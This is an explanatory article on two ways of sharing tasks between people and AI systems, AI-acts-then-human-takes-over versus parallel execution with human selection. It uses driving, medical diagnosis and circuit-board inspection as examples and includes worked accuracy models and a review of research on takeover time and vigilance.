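# AI acts and a human takes over, or both do the task and a human chooses: two ways of sharing work

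## What the two sequences are

People now share many tasks with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including driving cars, steering robots from a distance, reading medical scans and inspecting goods in factories. Two ways of sharing the work recur across these fields. In one, the AI does the task while a person watches it or checks the result, and steps in when something goes wrong. In the other, a person and the AI each do the whole task separately, and a person picks the better result. Both rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, but the person's job is quite different in each.

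A factory that makes printed circuit boards could use a camera and software to check every board for missing parts and cracked solder, and could share this work with a human inspector in two ways. In the first, the software sorts the boards into good and faulty, then a worker reviews the sorting and corrects any mistakes. In the second, the software and the worker both inspect every board, and the worker doesn't know the software's verdict. The verdicts usually match, but when they differ, someone examines the board again and decides. Experimenters have compared inspection lines of this kind, and the example also serves to define the terms.

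The line where the worker comes after the machine uses a monitor-and-takeover sequence, in which the AI does the task first and a person watches it or checks its work, taking over when it fails. The line with two full inspections uses parallel execution with selection, in which the person and the AI each do the whole task without seeing the other's result, and a person then chooses between the results. The worker's judgment is independent only if the worker forms it without seeing the machine's result. If a red or green lamp above the camera shows the machine's verdict before the worker looks at the board, the factory still pays for two inspections but no longer gets an independent judgment.

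### What prompts the person to step in

In a monitor-and-takeover sequence, the person may have nothing to do until something prompts them to act, and sometimes the only prompt is what they notice while watching. A driver whose car steers and brakes for itself may have to notice unaided that it is drifting towards a barrier, because a system that has misread the lane markings will not raise an alarm about them. Constant watching also allows needless takeovers, in which the person steps in although the AI was doing the task correctly.

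Other systems issue a takeover request, a signal telling the person to take control. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divides the driver's response into perceiving the signal, making sense of it, taking in the road and the state of the vehicle, deciding, and carrying out the manoeuvre. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the visible failure, until the person is in control. It has to fit within the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble until it is too late to avoid the harm, and leave enough time for braking or steering. A system can only issue a request if it detects its own difficulty, so the driver still has to watch for difficulties it cannot detect.

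A routine check of finished work may also prompt the human to step in. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the assistant's answers, so the tutors could improve only later ones, and the researchers fed the comments back into the system just once during the study. A worker who checks circuit boards before they leave the factory, by contrast, can still stop a faulty one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such cases less by elapsed time than by whether the person can intervene before the result takes effect.

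### Who or what selects

On the line with two inspections, the worker who did one of them can also choose between the verdicts. The worker writes down an answer, sees the machine's answer, and keeps or changes the original. This adds little work, but it means workers judge their own answers, which they may defend out of pride or drop as soon as the machine disagrees.

A factory can instead bring in a tie-breaker, a second person who decides when the first person and the AI disagree. The tie-breaker inspects only the disputed boards, which keeps labor costs down but limits what the arrangement can catch. If the worker and the AI both miss the same hairline crack, the tie-breaker never sees the board. The benefit therefore depends on the two failing on different boards. When they fail on the same boards more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, and the extra inspection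 is less useful than it appears.

With a fixed rule, nobody needs to be present when the choice is made. The factory might scrap every board that either inspector rejects, or only those that both reject. The first rule catches more faults but wastes more sound boards. A person still selects in a sense, since somebody chose the rule beforehand. Baum and Laux call this kind of human influence anticipatory, meaning that the person sets limits before the system runs and can revise them after seeing how it behaves.

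### Arrangements that are neither

Much of the research on people and AI concerns a different arrangement, in which the AI gives a recommendation and a person sees it before deciding. Suppose the camera circles a suspect solder joint and leaves the worker to decide whether the board is faulty. This fits neither sequence, because the camera doesn't do the job while the worker stands by, and the worker doesn't judge the board independently of the camera.

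Advice and a later check can be hard to tell apart in practice. An advised worker is meant to judge the board and a checking worker the machine's verdict, but both look at a board with a ring on it. It helps to ask what happens if the worker does nothing. Baum and Laux call a person a gate when no result can come out without them, and a switch when the process runs by itself and the person can only stop or change it. An advised worker is a gate. A worker who checks later is a switch if unchecked boards go on to packing, and a gate if every board needs a signature. A gate is not always the safer design, because a person who signs everything by habit provides no oversight, as Baum and Laux point out.

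The order can also be reversed, so that the person acts and the AI watches. Huang and colleagues give the example of Toyota's Guardian system, in which the driver steers while a safety system monitors the surroundings and overrides the driver if it detects immediate danger. The machine then does the long monitoring for a rare event. Shared control differs from all of these arrangements because the person and the machine act at the same time and their efforts blend into one movement. When a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the steering wheel as the driver steers, for example, there are no separate results to compare and choose between.

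### How published classifications divide the field

Researchers have classified these arrangements in several ways, and their schemes do not match. One scheme, from the study of organisation design, has two dimensions. The first is whether the person and the algorithm make decisions in sequence, so that only one of them feeds directly into the final output, or in parallel, so that both do. The second is whether they have the same task or different tasks. Parallel execution with selection falls under parallel work on the same task. The case for duplicating work in this way is that errors in judgments can cancel out. For example, averaging two rough estimates of a share price may produce a better one.

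The monitor-and-takeover sequence fits this scheme less well. A worker who re-inspects boards after the machine does the same task in sequence, but a driver who takes the wheel at roadworks does what the car cannot. That looks more like specialisation, with the machine handling routine stretches and the person handling exceptions. The scheme also ties the right to overrule to who comes last. This works for a loan application passing from desk to desk but poorly for a moving car, because the driver holds that right for the whole trip and may never use it.

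Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three structures: full delegation to the AI, sequential decisions (from human to AI or from AI to human), and aggregated decisions, which combine human and AI decisions. They compare human and AI decision-making on five factors: how specific the search space is, how interpretable the process and outcome are, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision must be made, and how replicable it is. Parallel execution is a form of aggregation. During a single journey, a supervised self-driving car can shift from what looks like full delegation, while nothing goes wrong, to what looks like an AI-to-human sequence once the driver takes over.

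Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, searched five databases for work from 2013 to June 2023 and kept 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions. They found 131 distinct sequences of interaction in these articles and grouped them into seven patterns that can overlap. In 67 of the sequences, the person saw the AI's answer together with the problem, so the AI acted as an adviser. In 28, the person gave a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. In one such study, participants predicted the outcome of speed dates, looked at the AI's prediction, and answered again. This is close to parallel execution in which the same person selects, provided that the participant made a serious first attempt and did not enter something just to see the AI's answer.

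Delegation appeared in nine sequences, and in some of them the user could not supervise the decision after handing it over. One study averaged the separate answers of a person and an AI, and Gomez and colleagues had to file it under "Others". Their count suggests that researchers have studied advice far more than either sequence, at least for decisions on a screen. It provides little evidence about takeovers in general, because the reviewers excluded robots and games from their search.

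Another scheme comes from the psychology of human teams. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, applied it to 53 experimental papers and concluded that studies of "human-AI teaming" cover quite different kinds of team, which makes it doubtful that findings carry over from one kind to another. The scheme sorts teams partly by how their members depend on each other. In pooled work, each member contributes without interacting with the others. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and intensive work involves everyone at once. Two separate inspections are pooled work, and a check of finished boards is sequential. The watching driver again has no obvious place, since the driver doesn't wait for the car to finish and, on a quiet road, contributes nothing to the outcome.

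The schemes differ in how many questions they keep apart. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) separates eight dimensions for clinical decisions, including who controls whom, how far the tasks overlap, the order of the contributions, and how far the information overlaps. Information overlap is easy to forget. A radiologist and an AI may both have the whole task of reading a scan, while only the radiologist knows the patient's history, which is one reason they might fail on different patients.

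### What a single scale of levels leaves out

The best-known classification, a single scale of ten levels of automation, is older than any of these. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if the human asks at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

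Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6, from gate to switch, although the step looks no bigger than the others and the grouping that Gao and colleagues adopt puts both levels under "partial agent autonomy". Baum and Laux have the stronger argument, because if the operator falls asleep, the machine stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Every level of the scale divides one performance of a task between human and computer, so the scale leaves out parallel execution, in which each does the whole task. Nor does it record whether the person looked at the evidence before seeing the computer's suggestion. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe that scales of this type usually conflate sequencing (whose contribution comes first) with initiative (whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it, or waits for an instruction).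 They similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which can mean almost any of these arrangements and so reassures people without telling them what the human does. Gao and colleagues report a different objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that a single scale implies more automation must mean less human involvement. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, which allows for a highly automated machine that a person can effectively stop, but the two axes still do not show whether anyone made an independent judgment.

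Road vehicles have their own scale, the levels of driving automation in standard J3016 of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions; the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not need a human to take over within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive wherever a person could. Huang and colleagues single out the change in the driver's role between Levels 2 and 3 as significant. They also note that one trip can pass through several levels, and that the standard specifies who controls the car but not how driver and system should work together during a handover.

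### Which tasks allow two attempts

The SAE levels include nothing like parallel execution, which makes sense for driving. Once a car on a wet road has braked early, nobody can find out what would have happened if it had braked late, because an action changes the conditions for a second attempt. A judgment usually doesn't change its object, so a hundred people can read the same scan. The table applies this distinction to four fields. Telepresence means that a person sees and acts through a robot in another place. A remote operator is a person who watches, advises or drives such a robot or a vehicle from elsewhere.

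| Field | Monitor-and-takeover sequence | Parallel execution with selection | Can two results exist side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The car drives; the driver or a remote operator takes control when it fails | Person and AI each propose a route or a way round an obstacle, and a person picks one | Plans yes, manoeuvres no |
| Telepresence | The robot moves by itself; the remote operator steers when it gets stuck | Person and AI each plan a path or a grip before the robot moves | Plans yes, movements seldom |
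| Diagnosis | The AI reads the scan; a doctor checks the reading and corrects it | Doctor and AI read the scan separately; the same doctor or another one settles differences | Yes, the scan stays the same |
| Inspection | The machine sorts the items; a worker checks its sorting | Machine and worker inspect every item; a tie-breaker or a rule settles differences | Yes, unless the test damages the item |

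The division between action and judgment has exceptions on both sides. Some judgments can't be repeated, because an inspector who saws through a solder joint to look inside prevents a second inspector from making the same cut. And some actions become judgments if the machine can wait. Huang and colleagues distinguish remote driving, in which an operator controls a robotaxi directly or shares control with it, from remote assistance, in which the operator gives higher-level guidance, such as confirming an uncertain decision by the car. A robotaxi travelling at fifty kilometres an hour can't wait for an operator to choose a path, but one that has stopped behind a delivery van could either show its plan straight away or let the operator choose first and then compare the two.

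### Five demands on the person

Either sequence can fail because the person cannot do their part. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions (which includes being able to stay attentive), and want to reduce the risk. For comparing the two sequences, it is more practical to use five demands: attention, time, information, skill, and authority to act. The person's intentions matter too, but a driver who wants to prevent a crash may be unable to if they have half a second left or the brake does not work.

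The two sequences differ most visibly in the attention they demand. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles fails if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, however conscientious the overseer is. The worker who inspects every circuit board separately from the machine can still get tired or bored, but is busy inspecting rather than waiting for the machine to make a mistake.

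In a takeover, the person has to act within a time budget that depends on the road or the robot and that they cannot extend. In parallel execution, the person and the AI each do the full task, and settling their differences takes additional time. A hospital short of radiologists may find this extra work a bigger problem than a risk of occasional error.

To take over, a person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has been looking elsewhere has to rebuild it first, and remote operators have to build it through cameras and screens. A person who chooses between two results needs to see both, and preferably the board or the scan as well. The person who produced one of the results should not see the system's result before finishing their own. Baum and Laux use a looser test than parallel execution requires.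 They count a person's thinking as separate from the system's if the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means. Their example is a radiologist who reviews a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) on which an AI has flagged likely abnormalities. For the radiologist's judgment to be independent, they must have read the image before seeing the flags.

Skills weaken without practice. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation can leave people with a harder job and less practice at it. A driver takes over when the car has met something it could not handle, perhaps after an hour of not driving. Parallel execution keeps people in practice because they still do the ordinary cases as well as the difficult ones. But it also requires the skill of judging which of two results is better, which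 can be hard for someone who has just produced one of them.

Authority to act covers both the physical means and the standing to use them. A stop button that does not work gives a person only the appearance of influence, as Sterz and colleagues remark, and so does a workplace that ignores the person's reports. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues could largely decide for themselves how to review, but they could not see whether their comments changed anything, and changes to the interface did not fix this. A tie-breaker on the circuit-board line needs the power to have a board scrapped after the machine has passed it, even when the factory is behind on orders.

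## What simple models predict about errors and time

Suppose the machine and the worker at the circuit-board factory both judge whether each board is faulty. The machine is right on 95% of boards and the worker on 90%. Their errors are independent, so the worker is no more likely to be wrong on boards the machine gets wrong than on any others. These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented. The example shows which quantities matter in each sequence and how much the person has to contribute before either sequence does better than the machine alone.

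### The same boards through both sequences

In the monitor-and-takeover sequence, the machine gives a verdict on every board and the worker checks it. A board ends up with the right verdict if the machine was right and the worker did not spoil it, or if the machine was wrong and the worker noticed in time and corrected it. Let pA be the AI's accuracy, d the chance that the person notices an AI error in time, r the chance of a right result after a takeover, and f the chance of a needless takeover when the AI is right. Then:

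accuracy = pA × (1 − f × (1 − r)) + (1 − pA) × d × r

With d = 0.6, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the first part is 94.9% and the second is 2.7%, for a total of 97.6%. The worker steps in on about 4% of boards and removes roughly half of the machine's errors.

Needless takeovers do almost no harm here, because the worker makes few of them and usually reaches the right verdict anyway. They matter more as the AI improves. If the machine were right 99.9% of the time, the same worker would correct about five of its wrong verdicts in every 10,000 boards and overturn about ten of its right ones. The factory would make fewer errors without the worker, unless the worker also became much more reluctant to step in.

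In parallel execution with selection, the machine and the worker both inspect every board. Both are right on 85.5% of boards and both are wrong on 0.5%, which leaves 14% on which they disagree. If pH is the person's accuracy and q the chance of picking the right result when the two differ, then:

accuracy = pH × pA + q × (share of disagreements)

Even a perfect chooser would reach only 99.5%, because nobody looks again at a board on which both made the same mistake. The machine is right in 9.5 of the 14 disagreements per hundred boards, so someone who always sided with it would have a q of 0.68 and match its 95% accuracy. A chooser therefore needs a q above 0.68 to beat the machine alone, and a q of 0.86 to match the takeover figure of 97.6%.

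The takeover sequence can also bring the line to at most 99.5% accuracy, if the worker notices every machine error, never steps in needlessly and gets nine corrections in ten right. On these assumptions, neither order of work is better in principle. They differ in how people lose accuracy, which happens when they overlook errors while monitoring or choose the wrong answer while selecting.

The two arrangements also require different amounts of labor. For a batch of 1,000 boards, selection requires a person to inspect every board fully and make 140 choices. Takeover requires only about 40 interventions, but the worker has to check all 1,000 boards to find those 40. If a proper check takes as long as a full inspection, takeover saves the factory very little. Quicker checks save money but are likely to lower d.

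### Who settles the disagreements

The value of q depends on who chooses. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula for a tie-breaker who judges the disputed case afresh. They assume that the second person is as accurate as the first and that all errors are independent:

accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

The three terms cover the boards where the first worker and the machine are both right, those where only the first worker is right and the tie-breaker sides with the worker, and those where only the machine is right and the tie-breaker sides with the machine. With the factory's numbers, the result is 98.1%. This is higher than the takeover figure because the tie-breaker's accuracy of 0.9 in effect replaces q.

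It also needs only 1.14 human judgments per board on average. A vote among three workers, in which the third looks only when the first two disagree, reaches 97.2% accuracy and takes 2.18 judgments per board. More generally, the paper's algebra shows that replacing one of the three human voters with an AI raises accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the average human, and lowers it when the AI is less accurate.

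The alternative is to let the first worker decide whether to give way. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model this as a person responding to advice. The hit rate (HR) is how often people follow the AI when it contradicts them and is right, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often they follow it when it contradicts them and is wrong:

accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pA × HR

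Across ten pooled datasets, when people disagreed with the advice, they followed it in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong, a false-alarm rate of 20%. With those rates, the factory's accuracy is 92.3%, which is better than the worker alone but worse than the machine alone, because the worker mostly sticks to the first answer while the machine is more often right. This accuracy corresponds to a q of 0.49, about the same as deciding each disputed board by coin toss.

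The machine in the factory is more accurate than the AI systems in those datasets, which were right 77% of the time overall, so people might defer to it more. Even so, the gap is large. A worker who still resisted 80% of the wrong advice would have to accept 62% of the right advice to match the machine.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates a general reluctance to take advice from an inability to tell good advice from bad. Either can cause a low q. Greater willingness alone would help the worker only up to a point, because a worker who could not tell right advice from wrong would do best by accepting all of it, and would then match the machine's 95% but never exceed it. When the AI is more accurate than the person, as Berger and colleagues show, ready acceptance can beat even the tie-breaker arrangement, since the tie-breaker is also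 a human. When the person is more accurate, they need both general scepticism and the ability to recognise the few cases in which the AI is right.

The formula assumes that people already have their own answer when the AI's advice arrives, and that they keep it whenever the AI agrees. So although the paper presents this as a model of AI as adviser, it fits parallel execution at least as well, provided the same person does the task and chooses between the answers. If the person sees the AI's answer first, pH has no clear meaning.

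### When both make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that the worker's and the machine's errors are independent. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 3% of boards rather than 0.5%, perhaps because some cracks are too fine for either to detect, and that their individual accuracies stay the same. They now disagree on only 9% of boards, and the ceiling falls to 97%. The machine is right in seven of every nine disagreements, so the break-even q rises to 0.78.

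Overlapping errors lead to fewer disagreements, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. When both agree, the verdict is right 99.4% of the time if their errors are independent and 96.7% of the time if their errors overlap.

Correlated errors also reduce accuracy in the takeover sequence. The machine errs on five boards in a hundred, and the worker would get three of those five wrong too, so the chance of a right result after a justified takeover falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Accuracy drops to 96.1% even if the worker notices as many errors as before. That assumption is optimistic, because a worker who cannot see a crack has little reason to question a machine that also missed it.

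| Arrangement | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, both wrong on 3% of boards | Human work per 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95.0% | 95.0% | None |
| Worker alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1,000 inspections |
| Takeover, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.01 | 97.6% | 96.1% | 1,000 checks and about 40 interventions |
| Selection by a perfect chooser | 99.5% | 97.0% | 1,000 inspections, then 140 choices (90 with overlap) |
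| Selection by a tie-breaker | 98.1% | 96.1%, or 93.9% if the two workers' errors also overlap | 1,140 inspections (1,090 with overlap) |
| Selection by the first worker, who accepts 34% of right advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice | 92.3% | 92.0% | 1,000 inspections, then 140 choices (90 with overlap) |

The lower tie-breaker figure comes from an extended version of the formula in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. It uses Cohen's kappa to measure dependence between two parties. Kappa is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. In the factory, the worker and the machine agree on 91% of boards, compared with 86% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. If kappa is the same between the two workers, the tie-breaker tends to fail on the boards that the first worker got wrong, and the line does worse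 than the machine would by itself.

Real data look more like this second case than the first. Berger and colleagues tested the tie-breaker method on six existing datasets covering skin cancer images, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of criminal rearrest. In all six, people agreed with the machine, and with each other, more than their accuracies alone would explain. The tie-breaker method was more accurate than a three-person vote in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, including the one where the machine was only slightly better than individual people. The paper's case for keeping people therefore has to rest on grounds other than accuracy, mainly that a human approves every final decision.

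In five of the six datasets, people resembled each other more than they resembled the machine. A machine no better than a human colleague can therefore add more as the second inspector, because it is less likely to repeat the first person's mistakes. Engineers have long treated redundancy in this way. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled the user and the computer as one system whose dependability often rests on redundancy and on diversity between the two.

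Two inspectors who work separately can still make the same errors. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, a preprint based on simulations, points out that parties who commit to their answers privately can share errors through common training data, common tools or cases that are hard for everyone. A factory's records may not show whether two inspectors agreed because they shared a weakness or because one copied the other. Hiding each inspector's verdict from the other helps to distinguish the two, because it prevents copying but leaves shared weaknesses in place. If the rate of agreement stays high, copying was not the main cause.

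### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who weighs an AI's answer against their own evidence can also misjudge how much the answer adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which combining evidence helps a lot. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A single positive result means only a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent positives raise the chance to 83.1%. If the AI only repeated what the doctor had already seen, the chance would stay at 6.5% after the second positive.

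Their general model covers the cases between these extremes. The person and the AI each have some of the many small clues about an unknown quantity, and each averages the clues it has. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person would know λ and discount the repeated clues, so seeing the AI's answer could never make that person's decisions worse on average.

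The model's more realistic person shows correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's answer as independent evidence although it partly rests on the same clues. The shared clues then count twice. The model measures the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. With τ0 for the precision of prior knowledge, τH for the person's and τA for the AI's, the expected squared error of the assisted person is:

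loss = 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss if the two sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH) and the AI alone 1/(τ0 + τA). Comparing the three losses gives a cutoff at λ = 1/2. When the person has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. When the person has more than half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1).

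Suppose prior knowledge and the person each have a precision of 1, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. Adding an AI with a precision of 0.5 slightly raises the expected loss, from 0.500 to 0.507. Complementarity, where the two together beat either alone, occurs only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.1. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. The range narrows as the overlap grows, and with these precisions it disappears at λ = 0.75. At higher overlaps, whichever of the two is more precise should work alone.

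Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that people never learn to discount what they already know, and it disappears in the version with a rational person. They also treat λ as fixed for each field, which holds while the AI draws on the same pool of clues but may fail if it gets new sensors or new kinds of data. They don't measure λ for any actual job, so the cutoffs describe a mechanism, but a hospital can't yet use them to decide what to do.

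The model concerns AI as an adviser, but the same mistake can arise when a worker and a machine do the task in parallel. A rule that accepts every verdict on which they agree counts their agreement as corroboration. If both depend on the same blurred photograph, the rule gives that agreement too much weight, even if nobody reasons badly.

### Takeover time and the time budget

Time enters the formulas only through the words "in time" in the definition of d. A worker who checks finished boards may have all afternoon, but for a driver, noticing an error helps only if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget. In a task like driving, d is the chance that the person notices the error multiplied by the chance that they then take over within the budget. The figure of 0.6 could describe a driver who notices 75% of errors and takes control in time in 80% of those cases.

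The slow responses matter more than the average. Suppose ten drivers have a budget of five seconds, and nine take over in two seconds and one in twelve. Their average is three seconds, but the slowest driver crashes. If all ten took four seconds, the average would be worse but nobody would crash. Training the nine fast drivers to respond in one second would lower the average but would not prevent the crash. A mean takeover time from a simulator therefore cannot show by itself that a budget is long enough. The designer needs to know how many people exceed the budget, and how long the budget is in the worst situations that are likely to occur.

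*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws similar conclusions for industrial plants and aircraft. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. A human can handle the shutdown if the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Between these cases, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, provided that the training covers every category of failure.

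She also explained why people who take over quickly are often badly informed. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant at once has not had that time, and acts on minimal information.

Automation can also use up most of the time an operator has to deal with a fault before the operator sees any sign of it. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides the trend until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor the variables they are correcting for unusual movements.

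In parallel execution, the result is ready once both the AI and the human have finished and somebody has chosen between their answers. This is too slow for steering a moving car but usually fast enough for a scan that a doctor must report by the next day.

### The cases that automation leaves behind

In the worked example, r is 0.9 because the worker is as good at correcting the machine's errors as at inspecting ordinary boards. Bainbridge's best-known argument gives a reason to doubt this. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix, weighted towards abnormal situations. Something is usually wrong when the operator takes over, so the operator then needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

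Operators who only monitor an automated process also lose practice at controlling it. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced plant operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may perform like an inexperienced operator. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

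Knowledge fades in the same way, because people most easily retrieve what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of monitors would not have those skills.

She also had doubts about d. She concluded from vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators will not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

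Even an attentive worker may be unable to judge a machine's decisions well. A factory may install a machine because it makes better decisions than the worker, and then ask the worker to check those decisions. If the machine considers more factors than the worker can follow, the worker can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This limits the chooser in parallel execution as much as the monitor, though a chooser who has inspected the board has a definite answer of their own to compare with the machine's.

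If the leftover cases are harder and the worker is out of practice, r might be 0.6 instead of 0.9, and accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.4%. If the worker also notices only 30% of the machine's errors, accuracy falls to 95.5%, and paying someone to check every board gains the factory only half a percentage point.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper with no measurements that could be used to set d or r for a modern AI system. It also allows for exceptions, since operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The problem is therefore most severe where the automation works best. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical, but warned that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Parallel execution avoids the loss of practice but gives up the labor savings that the machine was supposed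 to provide.

### What the formulas leave out

In most real tasks, some errors are worse than others, but a single accuracy figure treats them all as equally bad. Scrapping a sound board wastes a few dollars, while shipping a cracked one may cause a fire. *The hybrid confirmation tree* accounts for this by adjusting how readily the machine flags a case. At one extreme the machine flags everything, and a board passes only if both workers clear it. At the other it flags nothing, and the factory scraps a board only if both workers reject it. The settings in between offer trade-offs that a simple vote among people does not.

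An earlier analysis, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gives a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms with the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose one board in 100 is faulty. A worker misses 10% of the faulty boards and rejects 2% of the sound ones, while a machine misses 4% and rejects 6%. The worker is right about 97.9% of the boards and the machine about 94.0%. If missing a faulty board costs ten times as much as rejecting a sound one, the worker is also cheaper. If it costs a hundred times as much, the machine is cheaper.

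The formulas also treat d, r, f and q as fixed properties of a person, but in practice they depend on the arrangement. A worker who knows that a machine will inspect the same board may look less carefully, which would lower pH even if no one has seen the machine's result. A tie-breaker sees only disputed boards, which are probably harder than average, so someone with an accuracy of 0.9 on ordinary boards may be less accurate on these.

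The most serious omission in the model of the takeover sequence is that d may depend on pA, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Suppose the factory upgrades its machine from 95% to 97% accuracy, and the worker, who now sees fewer mistakes, notices only 20% of them instead of 60%. The accuracy of the whole line then falls from 97.6% to 97.4%.

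## Simulator and laboratory studies of drivers who monitor and take over

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has to keep watching while nothing happens, notice when the car goes wrong, and then drive it to safety. Psychologists have studied all three tasks in laboratories, starting with the watching, decades before anyone could buy a self-steering car.

### What half an hour of watching does

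During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

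The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare events as people spend longer watching for them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies this research to tank crews, describes a two-hour experiment in which detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. In most later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. People also miss many signals at the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people had to find about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85% to about 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

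Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. The half-hour break restored performance completely. He warned some people that signals were more likely when an aircraft on a second display was supposedly in danger, but this made no difference. Another group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. They then improved sharply, but the waiting had made them worse overall. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, Jenkins interrupted the watch for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline.

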